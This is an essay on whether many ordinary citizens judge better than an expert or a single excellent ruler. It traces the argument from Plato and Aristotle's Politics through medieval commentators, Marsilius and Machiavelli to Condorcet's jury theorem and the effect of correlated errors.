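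All the users in these passages are skilled. A horseman has learned to ride, and a flute-player has trained for years. So when Plato asks who uses a lawgiver's work, he can answer that the philosopher does, and ranking users above makers gives him another reason to put experts in charge. Aristotle's important change was to add the dinner guest, who needs no training. His other two examples are closer to Plato's. The pilot is an expert, and Aristotle's word for the person who judges the house means a household manager, who has a job to do there.

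In III.4, Aristotle compares the subject to a flute-maker and the ruler to the flute-player. This is nearly the reverse of what he needs in III.11, where the citizens are the users. The two passages can both be true, since a subject carries out the ruler's orders and also lives with the results. But then the distinction between users and makers is not enough by itself to settle who should judge whom in politics.

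The strength of the argument therefore depends a great deal on whether Athenian citizens were more like pilots or dinner guests. Many of them had served on the council, sat on juries or rowed in the fleet, and so knew something about how the city worked. All citizens would have this kind of experience under Aristotle's ideal, in which they take turns ruling and being ruled. The argument is weaker for a state whose citizens only receive what the government provides. The poet Samuel Taylor Coleridge, whom Paul Shorey quotes in a note to his translation of the *Republic*, thought that people who do a job for others generally know more about it than the people they serve, as a groom knows more about horses than his master.

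### What users can and cannot judge

Plato also has a reply to the dinner guest. In the *Theaetetus* (translated by Fowler, 1921), Socrates is attacking Protagoras's doctrine that each person is the measure of what is true for him. He leaves aside whether guests are the best judges of what they enjoy now or have enjoyed in the past. But he says that while a banquet is still being prepared, the cook can predict better than a guest with no training in cookery how much the guests will enjoy it. Likewise, a physician can tell better than a layman whether the layman is about to have a fever. Socrates then points out that laws also concern the future, because people make them to bring later benefits.

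Aristotle's example is about a dinner already eaten and Plato's is about one still to come, so the two are compatible. Together they suggest that the user argument supports audits better than elections, because citizens at an audit judge what an official has done, while voters must predict what a candidate will do. Aristotle uses the argument to defend both and does not mention this difference. In practice the difference was sometimes smaller, because the Athenians could re-elect a general as often as they liked. They elected Pericles fifteen years running, and after the first few years they had plenty of results to judge him by.

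Even in an audit, knowing the result may not be enough to assign blame. A guest can tell that the soup is too salty, but not whether the cook or the salt merchant is at fault. The Athenians faced this problem in 406 BC, after their fleet defeated the Spartans at Arginusae. The generals failed to rescue the crews of the wrecked ships and said that a storm had prevented them. The assembly condemned eight generals in a single vote and executed the six who had come home. Everyone knew that the sailors had drowned, but not whether any commander could have saved them. According to the historian Xenophon, the Athenians soon regretted the decision. This was a special trial, not an ordinary audit, but an ordinary court could make the same mistake.

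Users can also misread the result itself, because a treatment may hurt before it helps. In the *Gorgias*, Plato has Socrates imagine a cook prosecuting a doctor before a jury of children. The cook reminds them that the doctor cuts them, burns them and gives them bitter drinks, whereas he himself has given them all kinds of sweets. The doctor has no defence that they would understand. Other policies are pleasant at first and do their damage later, when the officials responsible have long since passed their audits. A city that stops repairing its walls saves money every year until someone attacks it. (Users who rate the answers of an AI system can make both kinds of mistake.)

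The complaints that Plato invents in the *Statesman* are more mixed than his joke about audits suggests. The patients complain that doctors cut and burn them, which a good doctor might well do. But they also say that doctors charge fees like tribute, spend little of the money on the sick and take bribes from relatives to kill them. Laymen need no medical training to understand evidence of a bribe. The Athenian audit covered an official's accounts as well as his conduct, and a jury of laymen can find missing money much more easily than a mistake in strategy. Lockwood similarly contrasts a jury that reviews an official's actions and accounts with an assembly that debates naval tactics.

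Aristotle's remarks on justice raise a different problem. In III.9, he says that most people are bad judges in their own case, and citizens judging their government are always judging partly in their own case. A house has one master, whose comfort is a reasonable test of it, but a city has rich and poor users, and a tax that suits one group may ruin the other. Each citizen may be the best judge of how the tax affects him and still be a poor judge of whether it is fair. The user argument can show that a tenant knows about his own roof, but to support judgments about a whole city it also needs some way of pooling what different citizens know.

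### Where the shoe pinches

The American philosopher John Dewey gave the best-known modern version of the user argument in *The Public and Its Problems* (1927). The journalist Walter Lippmann had recently argued that public affairs were too remote from ordinary people for their opinions to guide policy. Dewey described the proposal for rule by experts as a revival of Plato's philosopher-kings, with specialists in place of philosophers. He replied that the person who wears a shoe knows best that it pinches and where, even if the shoemaker is the best judge of how to fix it.

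The image of the pinching shoe is much older than Dewey. Plutarch tells of a Roman whose friends criticised him for divorcing his wife. He held out his handsome new shoe and said that none of them could tell where it pinched him. In both cases the wearer knows something that others cannot learn by looking at the shoe.

Dewey claims less for the user than Aristotle does. Aristotle's guest is the better judge of the whole dinner, but Dewey's wearer knows best only that the shoe pinches and where, and the shoemaker decides how to fix it. Dewey also leaves the investigation of social problems to experts, and requires only that ordinary people can judge how the findings bear on common concerns. He thinks that critics exaggerate how much intelligence this takes, and that better public information would improve everyone's judgment.

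This concession is limited, because Dewey does not let the experts set policy. He says their skill lies in discovering facts and making them known. He thinks technical skill is easiest to acquire in administration, where the general aims are already settled. He also argues that a ruling class of experts would lose touch with the needs it was supposed to serve, and that its knowledge of society would get worse as a result. On this view, the shoemaker needs to hear from the wearer to remain a good shoemaker. Plato's flute-maker depended on the player in the same way, but Dewey's wearer needs no special skill.

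Dewey's argument deals well with harms that people can feel, but less well with a comfortable shoe that slowly deforms the foot, because an expert may notice the damage years before the wearer does. Dewey would presumably answer with publicity, since he wants experts to tell the public what they find. But he admits that secrecy, prejudice and propaganda still stood in the way, and that until inquiry and publicity replaced them, nobody could know how well ordinary people could judge.

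## The one best man, the law and the person beyond comparison

In III.11 Aristotle compares the many with a few good citizens, and the powers in question are mainly electing officials and auditing them. From III.13 onwards he also compares the many with one outstanding man who might rule everything. The case for the many is harder to make against such a man, who is closer to the ruler Plato had in mind.

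Aristotle comes to the one best man through a dispute over who deserves office. The rich, the well-born, the good and the many each have some claim, because each group contributes something that a city needs. But any of these claims, taken far enough, would justify rule by a single person. If wealth gives a right to rule, then a man richer than all the rest should rule them. Even the many, if they claim power because they are stronger, would have to give way to one man stronger than all of them. Aristotle concludes that none of these principles is strictly right. The many can still answer the rich and the good by their own standards, since collectively the many are often richer and better. In this chapter, then, the argument from pooling is mainly a defence against excluding the many.

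### What the law leaves open

In III.15, Aristotle asks whether the best man or the best laws should rule. Supporters of kingship argue, as Plato's Stranger did, that laws provide only general rules and that it is absurd to practise any art by written rules. In Egypt, they say, a physician may change the treatment after the fourth day, or earlier at his own risk. Defenders of law reply that a ruler needs general principles anyway, and that law lacks the passions every human soul has. The supporters of kingship answer that a man deliberates better about particular cases.

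Aristotle accepts something from each side. The best man should make the laws, and the laws should have authority except where they go wrong. He then asks whether the one best man or everyone should settle cases that the law cannot decide, or cannot decide well. Assemblies already meet to deliberate and judge, he says, and their decisions all concern particular cases. Any one member may be inferior to the wise man, but Aristotle repeats the comparison with the shared feast and concludes that a crowd judges many things better than any individual.

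This claim is narrower than the one in III.11 and easier to believe. The many judge "many things" better, and they judge only cases the law leaves open. A court deciding whether a farmer moved a boundary stone needs facts scattered among his neighbours, who may lack the general understanding needed to draft a good law of inheritance. Aristotle also assumes that the many are free men who never act against the law and only fill the gaps it has to leave. Hatzistavrou takes this condition to apply to the superior multitude of III.11 as well. Aristotle is therefore comparing a king with a multitude that also has good laws, which gives the many a considerable advantage.

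### Whether a crowd is harder to corrupt

Aristotle also argues that the many are harder to corrupt than the few, just as a large quantity of water is harder to spoil than a little. When anger or some other passion overcomes one man, his judgment necessarily suffers, but a great number of people are unlikely to all get angry and go wrong at the same moment.

The claim that the many are harder to corrupt is separate from the claim that they judge better, because a judge may take a bribe despite being learned or misread the evidence despite being honest. If a crowd were no wiser than a king but harder to corrupt, people would still have a reason to prefer its verdicts, especially when it was checking officials who had something to hide.

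The comparison with water works best for bribery. A given amount of dirt does less harm in a lake than in a cup, and a given sum of money influences 501 jurors less than one judge. The *Athenian Constitution* approves of the people taking over the council's judicial powers on the grounds that money and favours corrupt a few more easily than many. A large jury is more expensive to bribe, but it can still be bribed. The same work reports that Anytus, later one of Socrates' accusers, was the first man to bribe an Athenian jury, when he was on trial as a general for losing the fort at Pylos.

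Suppose that anger spoils each man's judgment on one day in ten, independently of the others. A single ruler then judges badly on one day in ten, while a majority of five men goes wrong together on fewer than one day in a hundred. A larger body would do better still. Aristotle slightly understates the difficulty, because he says only that *all* the people are unlikely to be angry at once, and a vote goes wrong when just a majority of them are. The more serious difficulty is that people in a city often get angry about the same thing, so their bad days are not independent.

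In 427 BC the Athenians put down a revolt at Mytilene, a city on the island of Lesbos. According to the historian Thucydides, the assembly voted in anger to kill all the men and enslave the women and children, and it sent a ship with the order. The next day the Athenians had second thoughts, debated again and narrowly reversed the decision. A second ship arrived just in time to stop the massacre, though the Athenians still executed those they held most responsible. The assembly's size gave no protection on the first day, because the same event had enraged almost everybody. The night's delay did more good, and it might have calmed a king too.

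Aristotle's condition that the many keep to the law rules out some cases of this kind. At the trial of the generals after Arginusae, Socrates was one of the officials presiding over the assembly, and he refused to let it judge them all in a single vote because he thought this was illegal. A people that met Aristotle's condition would have tried them separately. But the condition does not rule out the assembly's decision to condemn Mytilene, which broke no law.

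Aristotle raises the objection that the many may split into factions, whereas one man is not divided against himself. He replies that their character is as good as the one man's. By "the many" he now means a body of good men and good citizens, whom he has asked the reader to imagine in case such virtue is too much to expect of a multitude. He calls their rule aristocracy and concludes that it is better than kingship, provided that a city can find enough men of equal virtue. His completed argument is therefore a defense of rule by a large body of good men, not by the unremarkable citizens of III.11.

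Even for good men the reply is only partly convincing. In Book V Aristotle says that people of outstanding virtue have the best grounds for rebelling and are the least inclined to do it, which supports the reply. But he also says there that sedition can arise when one part of a city grows out of proportion, as when the number of the poor increases unnoticed. Rich and poor can then disagree about what is fair even if no one takes a bribe or loses his temper. Having a king avoids this problem but creates others. In III.15 Aristotle says that a king will want his sons to succeed him, whatever they are like, and that expecting him to refuse them asks too much of human nature. A king also needs guards to enforce the law. Aristotle would give a lawful king enough guards to overpower one man or several, but not the people.

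### The physician who might be bribed

In III.16 Aristotle collects arguments, mostly presented as other people's, against a king who rules entirely by his own will. In Michael Pakaluk's translation, *Politics (Excerpts)* (2012), he begins with what "some people consider" contrary to nature, that one man should decide for citizens who are all alike. Equals deserve equal shares, these critics say, so they should take turns in office, and any arrangement for taking turns is already a law. The rule of law is the rule of god and reason alone, the argument goes, but a human ruler adds a wild beast, because desire and passion distort the judgment of even the best men.

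The critics also answer the comparison with medicine. A patient does badly if he doctors himself from a book, but a physician has no reason to depart from good practice out of friendship. He cures the patient and collects his fee, whereas people in office do many things out of spite and partiality. A patient who suspected that his enemies had bribed the physician to kill him would prefer the book.

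In this reply, the critics concede that the expert may know more than the book, but deny that knowledge is enough. The patient also needs a reason to trust the physician's motives, and citizens often lack such a reason to trust their rulers. This is a good argument against giving unlimited power to anyone whose motives are uncertain. It has no force against a ruler whom everyone knew to be just, and the Stranger's true ruler is just by definition. The critics' next point helps the many even less. They say that sick physicians call in other physicians because people judge badly in their own case. This is a reason for having a second judge, but the second judge in the example is another expert.

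The law these critics defend is also less rigid than the Stranger's tablets. Officials trained by the law use their best judgment in cases it leaves undecided, and they can amend it when experience suggests an improvement. The critics add that customary law is weightier than written law, so a man may be a safer ruler than the written code but not safer than custom.

### Ten councillors and many eyes

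One man also cannot supervise everything, so he will have to appoint subordinates. The critics ask what difference it makes whether they were there from the start or he chose them later. They cite two lines of Homer. The first, "two going together", comes from the *Iliad*, where the warrior Diomedes wants a companion for a night raid because one of two men may notice what the other misses. In the second, Agamemnon, the Greek commander at Troy, wishes for ten councillors like Nestor, the oldest and wisest of his advisers.

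Both examples support relying on several good minds rather than one, but not on the ordinary many, since Diomedes picks the cunning Odysseus and Agamemnon wants ten Nestors. Agamemnon also wants the Nestors as advisers and would presumably still make the decisions himself.

The many-limbed man of III.11 also returns in a new form. The critics say it would be strange if one person saw better with two eyes, or acted better with two hands and feet, than many people with many. They add that kings already recognise this, since they make their friends into extra eyes, ears, hands and feet. (The Persian king had an official called the King's Eye.) But a ruler can use a thousand informants and still keep every decision to himself. The critics try to meet this objection by arguing that friends are equals, so a king who thinks his friends fit to share power must think the same of anyone who is his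 equal. But Aristotle allows in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that unequal people can be friends. Friends whom a king has chosen for their loyalty may also all attend to the same things he does.

### A god among men

In III.17 Aristotle asks whether all this may be true in some cases and not in others. Where people are alike and equal, he says, it is neither just nor beneficial for one man to be master of everyone, with or without laws. But in III.13 he has already described a case where people are not alike. Suppose one person, or a handful too small to make up a city, has such excellence that the excellence and political capacity of all the others are not comparable with his or theirs. Such a person is no longer part of the city, and treating him as an equal would wrong him, because he is like a god among men. Aristotle adds that laws are for people who are equal in birth and capacity, and that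 such a man is himself a law.

Scholars disagree about what "not comparable" means (Buekenhout 2019, *Catching the Wren*). On one reading, this person's excellence outweighs everyone else's combined. On the other, which Richard Mulgan defends, it is of a different kind. Aristotle says elsewhere that two musical notes are comparable in sharpness, but that a note is not comparable with a pen or a taste. Pooling still matters on the first reading, because a bigger or better citizen body might outweigh the one person's excellence, but adding citizens makes no difference if that excellence differs in kind.

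Vander Waerdt (1985), in *Kingship and Philosophy in Aristotle's Best Regime*, takes the second view and connects the passage with the *Nicomachean Ethics*, where Aristotle mentions a superhuman, "heroic and divine" virtue like that of Homer's Hector. The word "comparable" supports this reading. But in III.17 Aristotle says that the man's virtue exceeds that of all the rest, which sounds like a measurement on a single scale.

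Riesbeck (2016), in *Aristotle on Political Community*, treats the exception as a consequence of the argument for the many. If office should go to whoever can manage the city best, and pooling usually gives the many that ability, then in unusual circumstances office should go to one man. This can happen because the people are too corrupt to govern themselves, or because one person would govern far better than they would, even though they would govern quite well. In the second case, the standard excludes citizens who are perfectly fit for politics. Following David Keyt, Riesbeck adds that this person would apparently have to manage the city better than any other group, *including groups to which he himself belongs*. A king who would do better with one good adviser does not meet this condition. Neither does anyone who fits Aristotle's remark about mixed food, that the better citizens do more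 good when combined with the many.

Aristotle says that anyone who tried to make laws for such a person would be ridiculous, and he recalls a fable told by Antisthenes, a follower of Socrates, in which the hares made speeches in the council of the beasts and demanded equality for all. Aristotle leaves out the lions' reply, but Vander Waerdt supplies it: "Where are your claws and teeth?" The fable is an odd choice, because the lions' strength explains why hares cannot make them obey, but not why they deserve to rule. Aristotle had rejected strength as a claim to power earlier in the same chapter.

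### Ostracism

Some cities banished people who stood out too far. Each year the Athenians decided whether to hold an ostracism. If they did, citizens scratched a name on a piece of broken pottery (*ostrakon*), and if at least 6,000 voted, the man named most often had to leave for ten years, though he kept his property. Aristotle says that democracies introduced the practice because they aim above all at equality. He finds the same policy elsewhere. The Argonauts left Heracles behind because he so far surpassed the rest of the crew. Periander, the tyrant of Corinth, cut off the tallest ears in a cornfield to advise a fellow tyrant, without a word, to get rid of outstanding citizens. Imperial Athens humbled its strongest allies, and the Persian king did the same to the Medes and the Babylonians.

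Aristotle thinks there is some political justice in ostracizing a man who has grown too powerful through wealth, friends or influence, though it would be better to design a constitution that never needed ostracism. He complains that cities have instead used it to serve factions. For example, Plutarch reports that in the last Athenian ostracism (about 416 BC), the two most likely victims, Nicias and Alcibiades, combined their supporters and had a third politician, Hyperbolus, sent away instead.

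Aristotle says that in the best constitution nobody would think it right to expel a man of outstanding virtue. The others could not rule over him either, since that would be like claiming to rule Zeus and dividing up his offices. The only course left is for everyone to obey such a man gladly and for him to be king for life. Vander Waerdt stresses that this applies to the best constitution alone, because its purpose is to make its citizens good and banishing such a man would contradict that purpose. On his reading, every other city of free men could justly ostracise even a man who is like a god among men.

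Aristotle does not consider whether the citizens might obey this man and still audit him. Yet his case for audits in Book VI rests on the claim that there is a bad element in every human being, and the critics in III.16 say that passion distorts the judgment of even the best men. The exception for this man is consistent with these remarks only if he really is more than human.

The citizens would also have to recognise him. In Book VII Aristotle says that permanent rulers would be better if they differed from their subjects as gods and heroes differ from men, first in body and then in soul, so that their superiority was beyond dispute. But in Book I he remarks that beauty of soul is harder to see than beauty of body, and practical wisdom belongs to the soul. Lockwood's review (2021) of *Aristotle on Political Community* notes that the *Politics* advises tyrants to keep power by becoming more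 like kings, which blurs the line between the two. Citizens looking for a man beyond comparison might therefore accept a tyrant who had followed this advice.

### Could there be such a person?

Aristotle is said to have tutored Alexander the Great, so readers have wondered whether he had a Macedonian in mind. Nagle (2000), in *Alexander and Aristotle's Pambasileus*, argues that the absolute king (*pambasileus*) is a real king who rules justly over cities and peoples, not a theoretical construct. Finlayson lists other views in *Aristotle and William H. Riker*. The commentators W. L. Newman and Richard Mulgan regard the superlative man as an empty hypothesis, while the legal philosopher Hans Kelsen attributes the praise of monarchy to Aristotle's familiarity with the Macedonian court.

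Buekenhout doubts the link with Alexander. Ancient writers report that Aristotle advised Alexander to treat the Greeks as friends and to be a master only to non-Greeks, which is hard to reconcile with advising him to rule Greek cities as a god. In the *Politics*, Aristotle calls it unnatural for a part to surpass the whole, and says in Book VII that superiority on this scale is not easy to find, though he adds that Scylax, a traveller, had reported such kings in India. In III.15 he says that early kingship arose because men of great virtue were rare, and that once many people of equal merit appeared, they no longer accepted one man's pre-eminence.

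This evidence favours treating the superior man as a limiting case that still serves a purpose in Aristotle's argument. Buekenhout counts five passages, in two different books, that describe the same godlike ruler, and Aristotle would hardly have returned so often to an idea he thought absurd. Riesbeck gives a good explanation of why he did. Such people are exceedingly rare, so naming them strengthens the case for the many by showing how much it would take to defeat it. Hardly any king who claims absolute power could meet this standard, and Riesbeck's earlier dissertation, *Monarchy and political community in Aristotle's Politics*, says that the defence of kingship partly serves to undermine the pretensions of actual monarchs.

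Riesbeck also tries to soften the exception by arguing that free citizens would willingly give the king supreme authority and would still share in ruling at lower levels. A 2017 review of his *Aristotle on Political Community* replies that citizens who only carry out policy may be doing little more than following rules. It also questions whether Aristotle had such a modern idea of consent. In the text, Aristotle requires citizens to obey gladly, which excludes a tyrant ruling by force, but he mentions no power to withdraw that obedience later.

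### What is left of the reply to Plato

The exception brings Aristotle closer to Plato than III.11 suggests. Both think that someone could in principle deserve power above the law, compare him to a god, and recommend law for cities that lack him. Buekenhout, citing Charles Kahn, says they differ in what they treat as normal. Plato starts from the ideal ruler, whereas Aristotle starts from equal citizens under law and admits the godlike ruler as an exception.

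Plato and Aristotle also disagree about what would qualify such a man to rule: Plato requires knowledge of the good, while Aristotle requires moral excellence and the practical wisdom to decide particular cases. Themistius, an orator of the fourth century AD, reports that Aristotle corrected Plato by saying that philosophy was unnecessary for a king and even a hindrance, and that a king should instead listen to true philosophers. Buekenhout observes that a king who needs advisers cannot be the god among men, so the remark probably concerns more ordinary kings.

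Aristotle therefore has no argument that the many could judge better than an incomparable person, or that they should be able to remove him. Against Plato he can say that actual rulers are not incomparable, that their motives need watching, and that many citizens under good laws will usually do better. These claims concern the people a city is likely to have, and they would not hold against even one real exception. But anyone who claimed to be that exception would need confirmation from people whose judgment he considered far worse than his own.

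## From medieval commentary to the jury theorem, 1270s to 1907

Scholars in Latin Europe could read the *Politics* only from the 1260s, when William of Moerbeke translated it. Many of them lived under kings, so they cared whether Aristotle's defence of the many or his exception for the outstanding man applied to their own world. Thomas Aquinas's *Commentary on the Politics* (translated 1963) breaks off in Book III, before the argument about the many. Peter of Auvergne, who taught in Paris, had completed the commentary by 1295.

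### Two kinds of multitude

Peter built his whole reading on Aristotle's passing remark that some multitudes hardly differ from animals, as Simonetta (2011) explains in *Searching for an uneasy synthesis between Aristotelian political language and Christian political theology*. In a beastlike multitude, Peter says, people have little or no reason and incline to the acts of beasts. Such a multitude should not rule at all, because its members lack reason both singly and together. In a well-ordered multitude, everyone has some reason, inclines towards prudence and is open to rational persuasion. Peter thinks it is better for these people to rule than a few virtuous men, since together they make something virtuous even if none of them is virtuous alone.

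The condition about persuasion is useful because it means the citizens can at least listen to one another when they meet. Someone who would never have thought of the best plan may accept it once another person explains it, so the assembly can do as well as its cleverest speaker. Peter also changes the example of music and poetry, taking it to be about composing works rather than judging them. He compares it to the growth of the arts and sciences, where one person discovers something and passes it on in a disordered form, and later people add to it and organize it. This kind of pooling can take centuries and doesn't require a meeting.

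Peter nevertheless remained a monarchist. Aristotle wrote that nothing prevents the claim from being true of some multitude, but Peter writes only that it may happen, and he doubts that one could find such a multitude. Simonetta traces this pessimism to Augustine, who saw human beings after the Fall as a mass of sinners in need of restraint. Peter adds that if one man surpasses everyone else in virtue, he should be king even over a well-ordered multitude. McGrade, Kilcullen and Kempshall (2012) think that Peter and his contemporary Giles of Rome wanted to accommodate Aristotle's views on the wisdom of the multitude without damaging the standing of kingship. The distinction between two multitudes suited this purpose because it let Peter accept the whole argument and still hold that it applied to almost no actual city. He based this conclusion on a general view of human nature and offered no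 evidence about how particular peoples had judged.

Walter Burley, an English commentator who borrowed heavily from Peter around 1340, was more hopeful. He says the king of England summons parliament to deal with difficult business because a multitude made up of the king, the nobles and the wise men knows and can do at least as much as the king alone. Burley reasons that a whole is worthier and more powerful than any of its parts, and that the wise are parts of the multitude. But his parliament looks more like the ten Nestors Agamemnon wished for than like Aristotle's unremarkable citizens. His principle about wholes and parts is also unreliable for judgment, since a foolish majority can outvote the wise members.

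### Marsilius on judging laws that others have drafted

Marsilius of Padua, in *Defensor Pacis* (1324), went much further and gave the many the power to make law. He wrote the book to refute the papacy's claim to authority over all secular rulers. In I.12 he argues that lawmaking belongs to whoever can make the best laws, and that this is the whole body of citizens or its "weightier part". When the whole body discusses a proposal, he says, it judges the truth more accurately and attends more carefully to the common advantage. He adds that no one knowingly harms himself. Like Aristotle, he excludes women, slaves, foreigners and children from the citizen body.

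Scholars disagree about whom Marsilius means by "the weightier part", because he says both the quantity and the quality of the people count. Conal Condren thought it might mean two or three magnates. Peonidis (2016), in *Marsilius of Padua as a Democratic Theorist*, argues that it means all the citizens or the great majority of them. He points out that Marsilius equates "the totality of the citizens" with "the weightier part" and devotes the whole of I.13 to refuting people who would leave lawmaking to the virtuous few. This seems right, since a defender of rule by two or three magnates would have had little reason to write that chapter.

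Marsilius concedes that most citizens could not draft a law, but argues in I.13 that people can often judge what they could not have invented, such as a picture, a house or a ship. He therefore has the citizens choose prudent and experienced men to draft the laws and bring them before the assembly. Any citizen may then say that something should be added, removed or changed, or that the whole proposal should be dropped, before the citizens accept or reject it. This procedure combines both of Aristotle's arguments, because the citizens judge as users of the law and also pool what they notice.

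Marsilius's reply works when a good answer is easier to recognise than to find. Some faults in a law are easy to recognise, such as a provision that would close a market on which half the town depends. But the citizens may not foresee that fixing the price of bread will cause a shortage, and the claim that no one knowingly harms himself doesn't rule out such a mistake. It doesn't protect minorities either, because a majority can harm them without harming itself.

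Marsilius has another image of pooling in I.11, where he calls the law "an eye resulting from many eyes". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Marsilius of Padua* explains that he means the experience of many generations, since one man alone can discover little or nothing. Mulieri (2023), in *Theorizing the multitude before Machiavelli*, traces the idea partly to the philosopher Ibn Rushd's theory of collective knowledge. Marsilius uses it to argue for preferring an old law to the discretion of a single judge, and it supports that conclusion well. It gives less reason to trust the present assembly, which can quickly repeal laws that rest on the experience of many generations.

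Some of Marsilius's case does not depend on the citizens judging better. He says that people obey a law more readily if they seem to have imposed it on themselves, and he prefers imperfect laws that citizens keep to perfect ones they ignore. He also lets the citizens elect the ruler and correct him if he breaks the law. According to Peonidis, they should overlook a trivial and passing offence, because punishing it would weaken public confidence for no good reason, but they may suspend or dismiss a ruler who persists.

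### Machiavelli's people and prince

In the 1510s, Niccolò Machiavelli compared a people with a prince in *Discourses on Livy* I.58, titled *That a people is wiser and more constant than a prince* in the Standard Ebooks edition. He admitted that every earlier writer was against him. Historians called the multitude fickle, and one of their examples was Manlius Capitolinus, whom the Romans condemned to death and soon mourned. Machiavelli answers that princes do the same, as when Alexander killed his friend Clitus and then grieved for him. He says a fair comparison sets a people under law beside a king under law, such as the king of France, and a lawless people beside a lawless prince. He thinks the people are better in both cases.

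His evidence is mostly Roman. In hundreds of years of elections, he claims, the Romans made fewer than four appointments they had reason to regret. He also says that a people that hears two equally able speakers on opposite sides nearly always chooses the sounder view. He gives no matching count of bad appointments by kings, so the Roman figure proves little. He is more persuasive about why the people have a bad reputation. Anyone can criticise the people openly, even when they are in power, but writers are careful about what they say of princes. If he is right, historians have recorded a larger share of the people's mistakes than of the princes'.

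Machiavelli concedes that princes are better at making laws and founding institutions, but says the people are better at maintaining them. He also argues that the people's errors are easier to correct, because a good man can talk an unruly people back to good sense, whereas only the sword can deal with a wicked prince. This supports popular government even if the people err as often as princes do, provided they can still be persuaded.

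### Condorcet's theorem

None of these writers could say how many ordinary people it takes to match one good judge, or how good each of them has to be. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, worked this out in 1785 in an essay on the probability of majority decisions. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012), in *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises*, report that Pierre-Simon Laplace first proved the result formally in 1812, and that it was then long forgotten until the economist Duncan Black rediscovered it in the twentieth century. It is now known as the jury theorem, and in its simplest form it assumes that:

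1. There are two possible answers, and one of them is correct whatever the voters think.
2. Every voter has the same competence, *p*.
3. The voters judge independently.
4. They all vote for the answer they believe correct, and the majority decides.

The probability that the majority is right is the sum of the probabilities of every result in which more than half the votes are correct. For an odd number of voters, *n*, this is:

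P(n) = Σ C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over k from (n + 1)/2 to n

Here *k* is the number of voters who are right, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick *k* people out of *n*. Suppose there are three voters and *p* is 0.6. All three are right 21.6% of the time and exactly two are right 43.2% of the time, so the majority is right 64.8% of the time, compared with 60% for each voter alone.

Adding two voters to a group can change the result only if the group was split by a single vote and both newcomers join the losing side. If one voter becomes three, and each is right with probability *p* = 0.6, the newcomers overturn a correct answer 9.6% of the time (0.6 × 0.4 × 0.4) and a wrong answer 14.4% of the time (0.4 × 0.6 × 0.6), so the group's accuracy rises 4.8 points, from 60% to 64.8%. For a group of any size, the ratio of wrong answers corrected to correct answers overturned is *p*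 to 1 − *p*. Each new pair therefore helps when *p* is above one half, makes no difference at exactly one half, and does harm below it.

| Number of voters | Majority right if p = 0.6 | If p = 0.5 | If p = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 50% | 40% |
| 3 | 65% | 50% | 35% |
| 11 | 75% | 50% | 25% |
| 41 | 90% | 50% | 10% |
| 101 | 98% | 50% | 2% |

About forty people who are each wrong two times in five can therefore match an expert who is wrong only one time in ten. As the group grows, its accuracy approaches 100%. This follows from the law of large numbers, because the share of correct votes settles closer to *p*, as the share of heads does when someone tosses a biased coin many times. The same is true of much weaker voters, but the group has to be larger. At *p* = 0.51, it needs about 4,100 people to be right 90% of the time. Dietrich and Spiekermann calculate that with 100,000 such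 people the chance of a mistake would be about one in eight billion. They take this as a sign that something is wrong with the assumptions, since no real electorate is so reliable.

The column for *p* = 0.5 fits people who have to judge a proof without knowing any geometry. They can only guess, and the majority of a thousand guesses is no more reliable than one guess. The last column, where *p* is below 0.5, is a bigger problem for a defender of the many. People who know nothing should be right half the time on a question with two answers, so they do worse than that only if something misleads them, such as a common prejudice. Condorcet warned that a very large assembly was likely to combine ignorance with prejudice on many subjects.

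Strnad (2025), in *Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance*, avoids this difficulty by assuming that voters know how likely they are to be right. A voter who knew he was usually wrong could vote against his own opinion and usually be right. But people rarely recognise their own prejudices, so the voters who most need this remedy can rarely use it.

The assumption of equal competence also matters. If an expert who is right 90% of the time votes with two people who are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right only 79% of the time. The expert would do better alone, despite Burley's principle that a whole surpasses its parts. Enlarging a group whose members differ in competence therefore does not always improve its judgment. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems*, a very large group still approaches certainty if its members' average competence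 stays above one half by some fixed margin.

### When everyone has the same evidence

Independence is the hardest assumption to satisfy. A secret ballot stops voters from copying one another, but it does not make their errors independent. Athenian jurors cast secret ballots after hearing the same speeches, so one convincing liar could mislead all 501.

Suppose the evidence is sound on nine questions out of ten, and each voter is right 60% of the time on those, but on the tenth the evidence misleads everyone. A majority of 41 voters is then right about 81% of the time, instead of the 90% it would reach if the evidence were always sound. Adding voters can't raise the group's accuracy above 90%, because even a million voters would get the tenth question wrong. The limit is almost the same if the bad evidence misleads only most people, because a large enough group will still almost always have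 a wrong majority.

Dietrich and Spiekermann illustrate this with a government that asks a panel of economists in late 2007 whether a recession is coming. The economists never communicate, but they read the same statistics and use the same theories about financial markets. If the published accounts make the banks look healthier than they are, most of the economists will be wrong. Even weather that gives them all headaches could lead them to make mistakes at the same time. If 80% of the panel's questions are easy, meaning that each economist is more likely to be right than wrong, and the rest are misleading, the panel's accuracy approaches 80% as more economists join.

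Once the accounts, the theories and the weather are fixed, the remaining errors are personal, and it is reasonable to treat them as independent, as the original theorem requires. But the theorem also requires everyone's competence to be above one half, which is no longer a reasonable assumption, because on some sets of evidence nearly everyone goes wrong. Dietrich and Spiekermann therefore replace this assumption with a weaker one, that voters meet helpful questions at least as often as equally misleading ones. For example, a competence of 0.7 must be at least as common as a competence of 0.3. Under this condition they prove that larger groups are still more accurate than smaller ones, but that accuracy levels off below 100% if any questions are misleading.

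If the condition fails, a crowd can do worse than one of its members. In another of their examples, half the questions are easy, and each voter gets them right 99% of the time. The other half are slightly misleading, and each voter gets them right 49% of the time. A single voter is right 74% of the time overall. A huge crowd gets every easy question right and every misleading one wrong, so it is right only 50% of the time.

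The ceiling is not a reason to prefer one expert who relies on the same evidence, since evidence that misleads the voters will probably mislead him too. A person with a different source of evidence may help more than another thousand voters without one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a case where every new member brings a new source, as when each doctor on a panel runs a separate test on the same patient. Accuracy could then keep rising towards 100%, but only if no common fault affects all the tests. Strnad notes that discussion can help if it spreads all the evidence, or harm if it spreads only one piece and people overlook the rest.

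### How much correlation a majority can bear

Mathematicians have also asked how large a crowd's shared errors can be before they cancel the benefit of numbers. They measure the correlation between two people's votes, which is 0 if one person is equally likely to be right whether or not the other is, and 1 if they are always right or wrong together. Even a small correlation between every pair of voters removes much of the benefit of numbers. At a correlation of 0.1, the share of correct votes among 1,000 people fluctuates as much as it would among about ten independent people.

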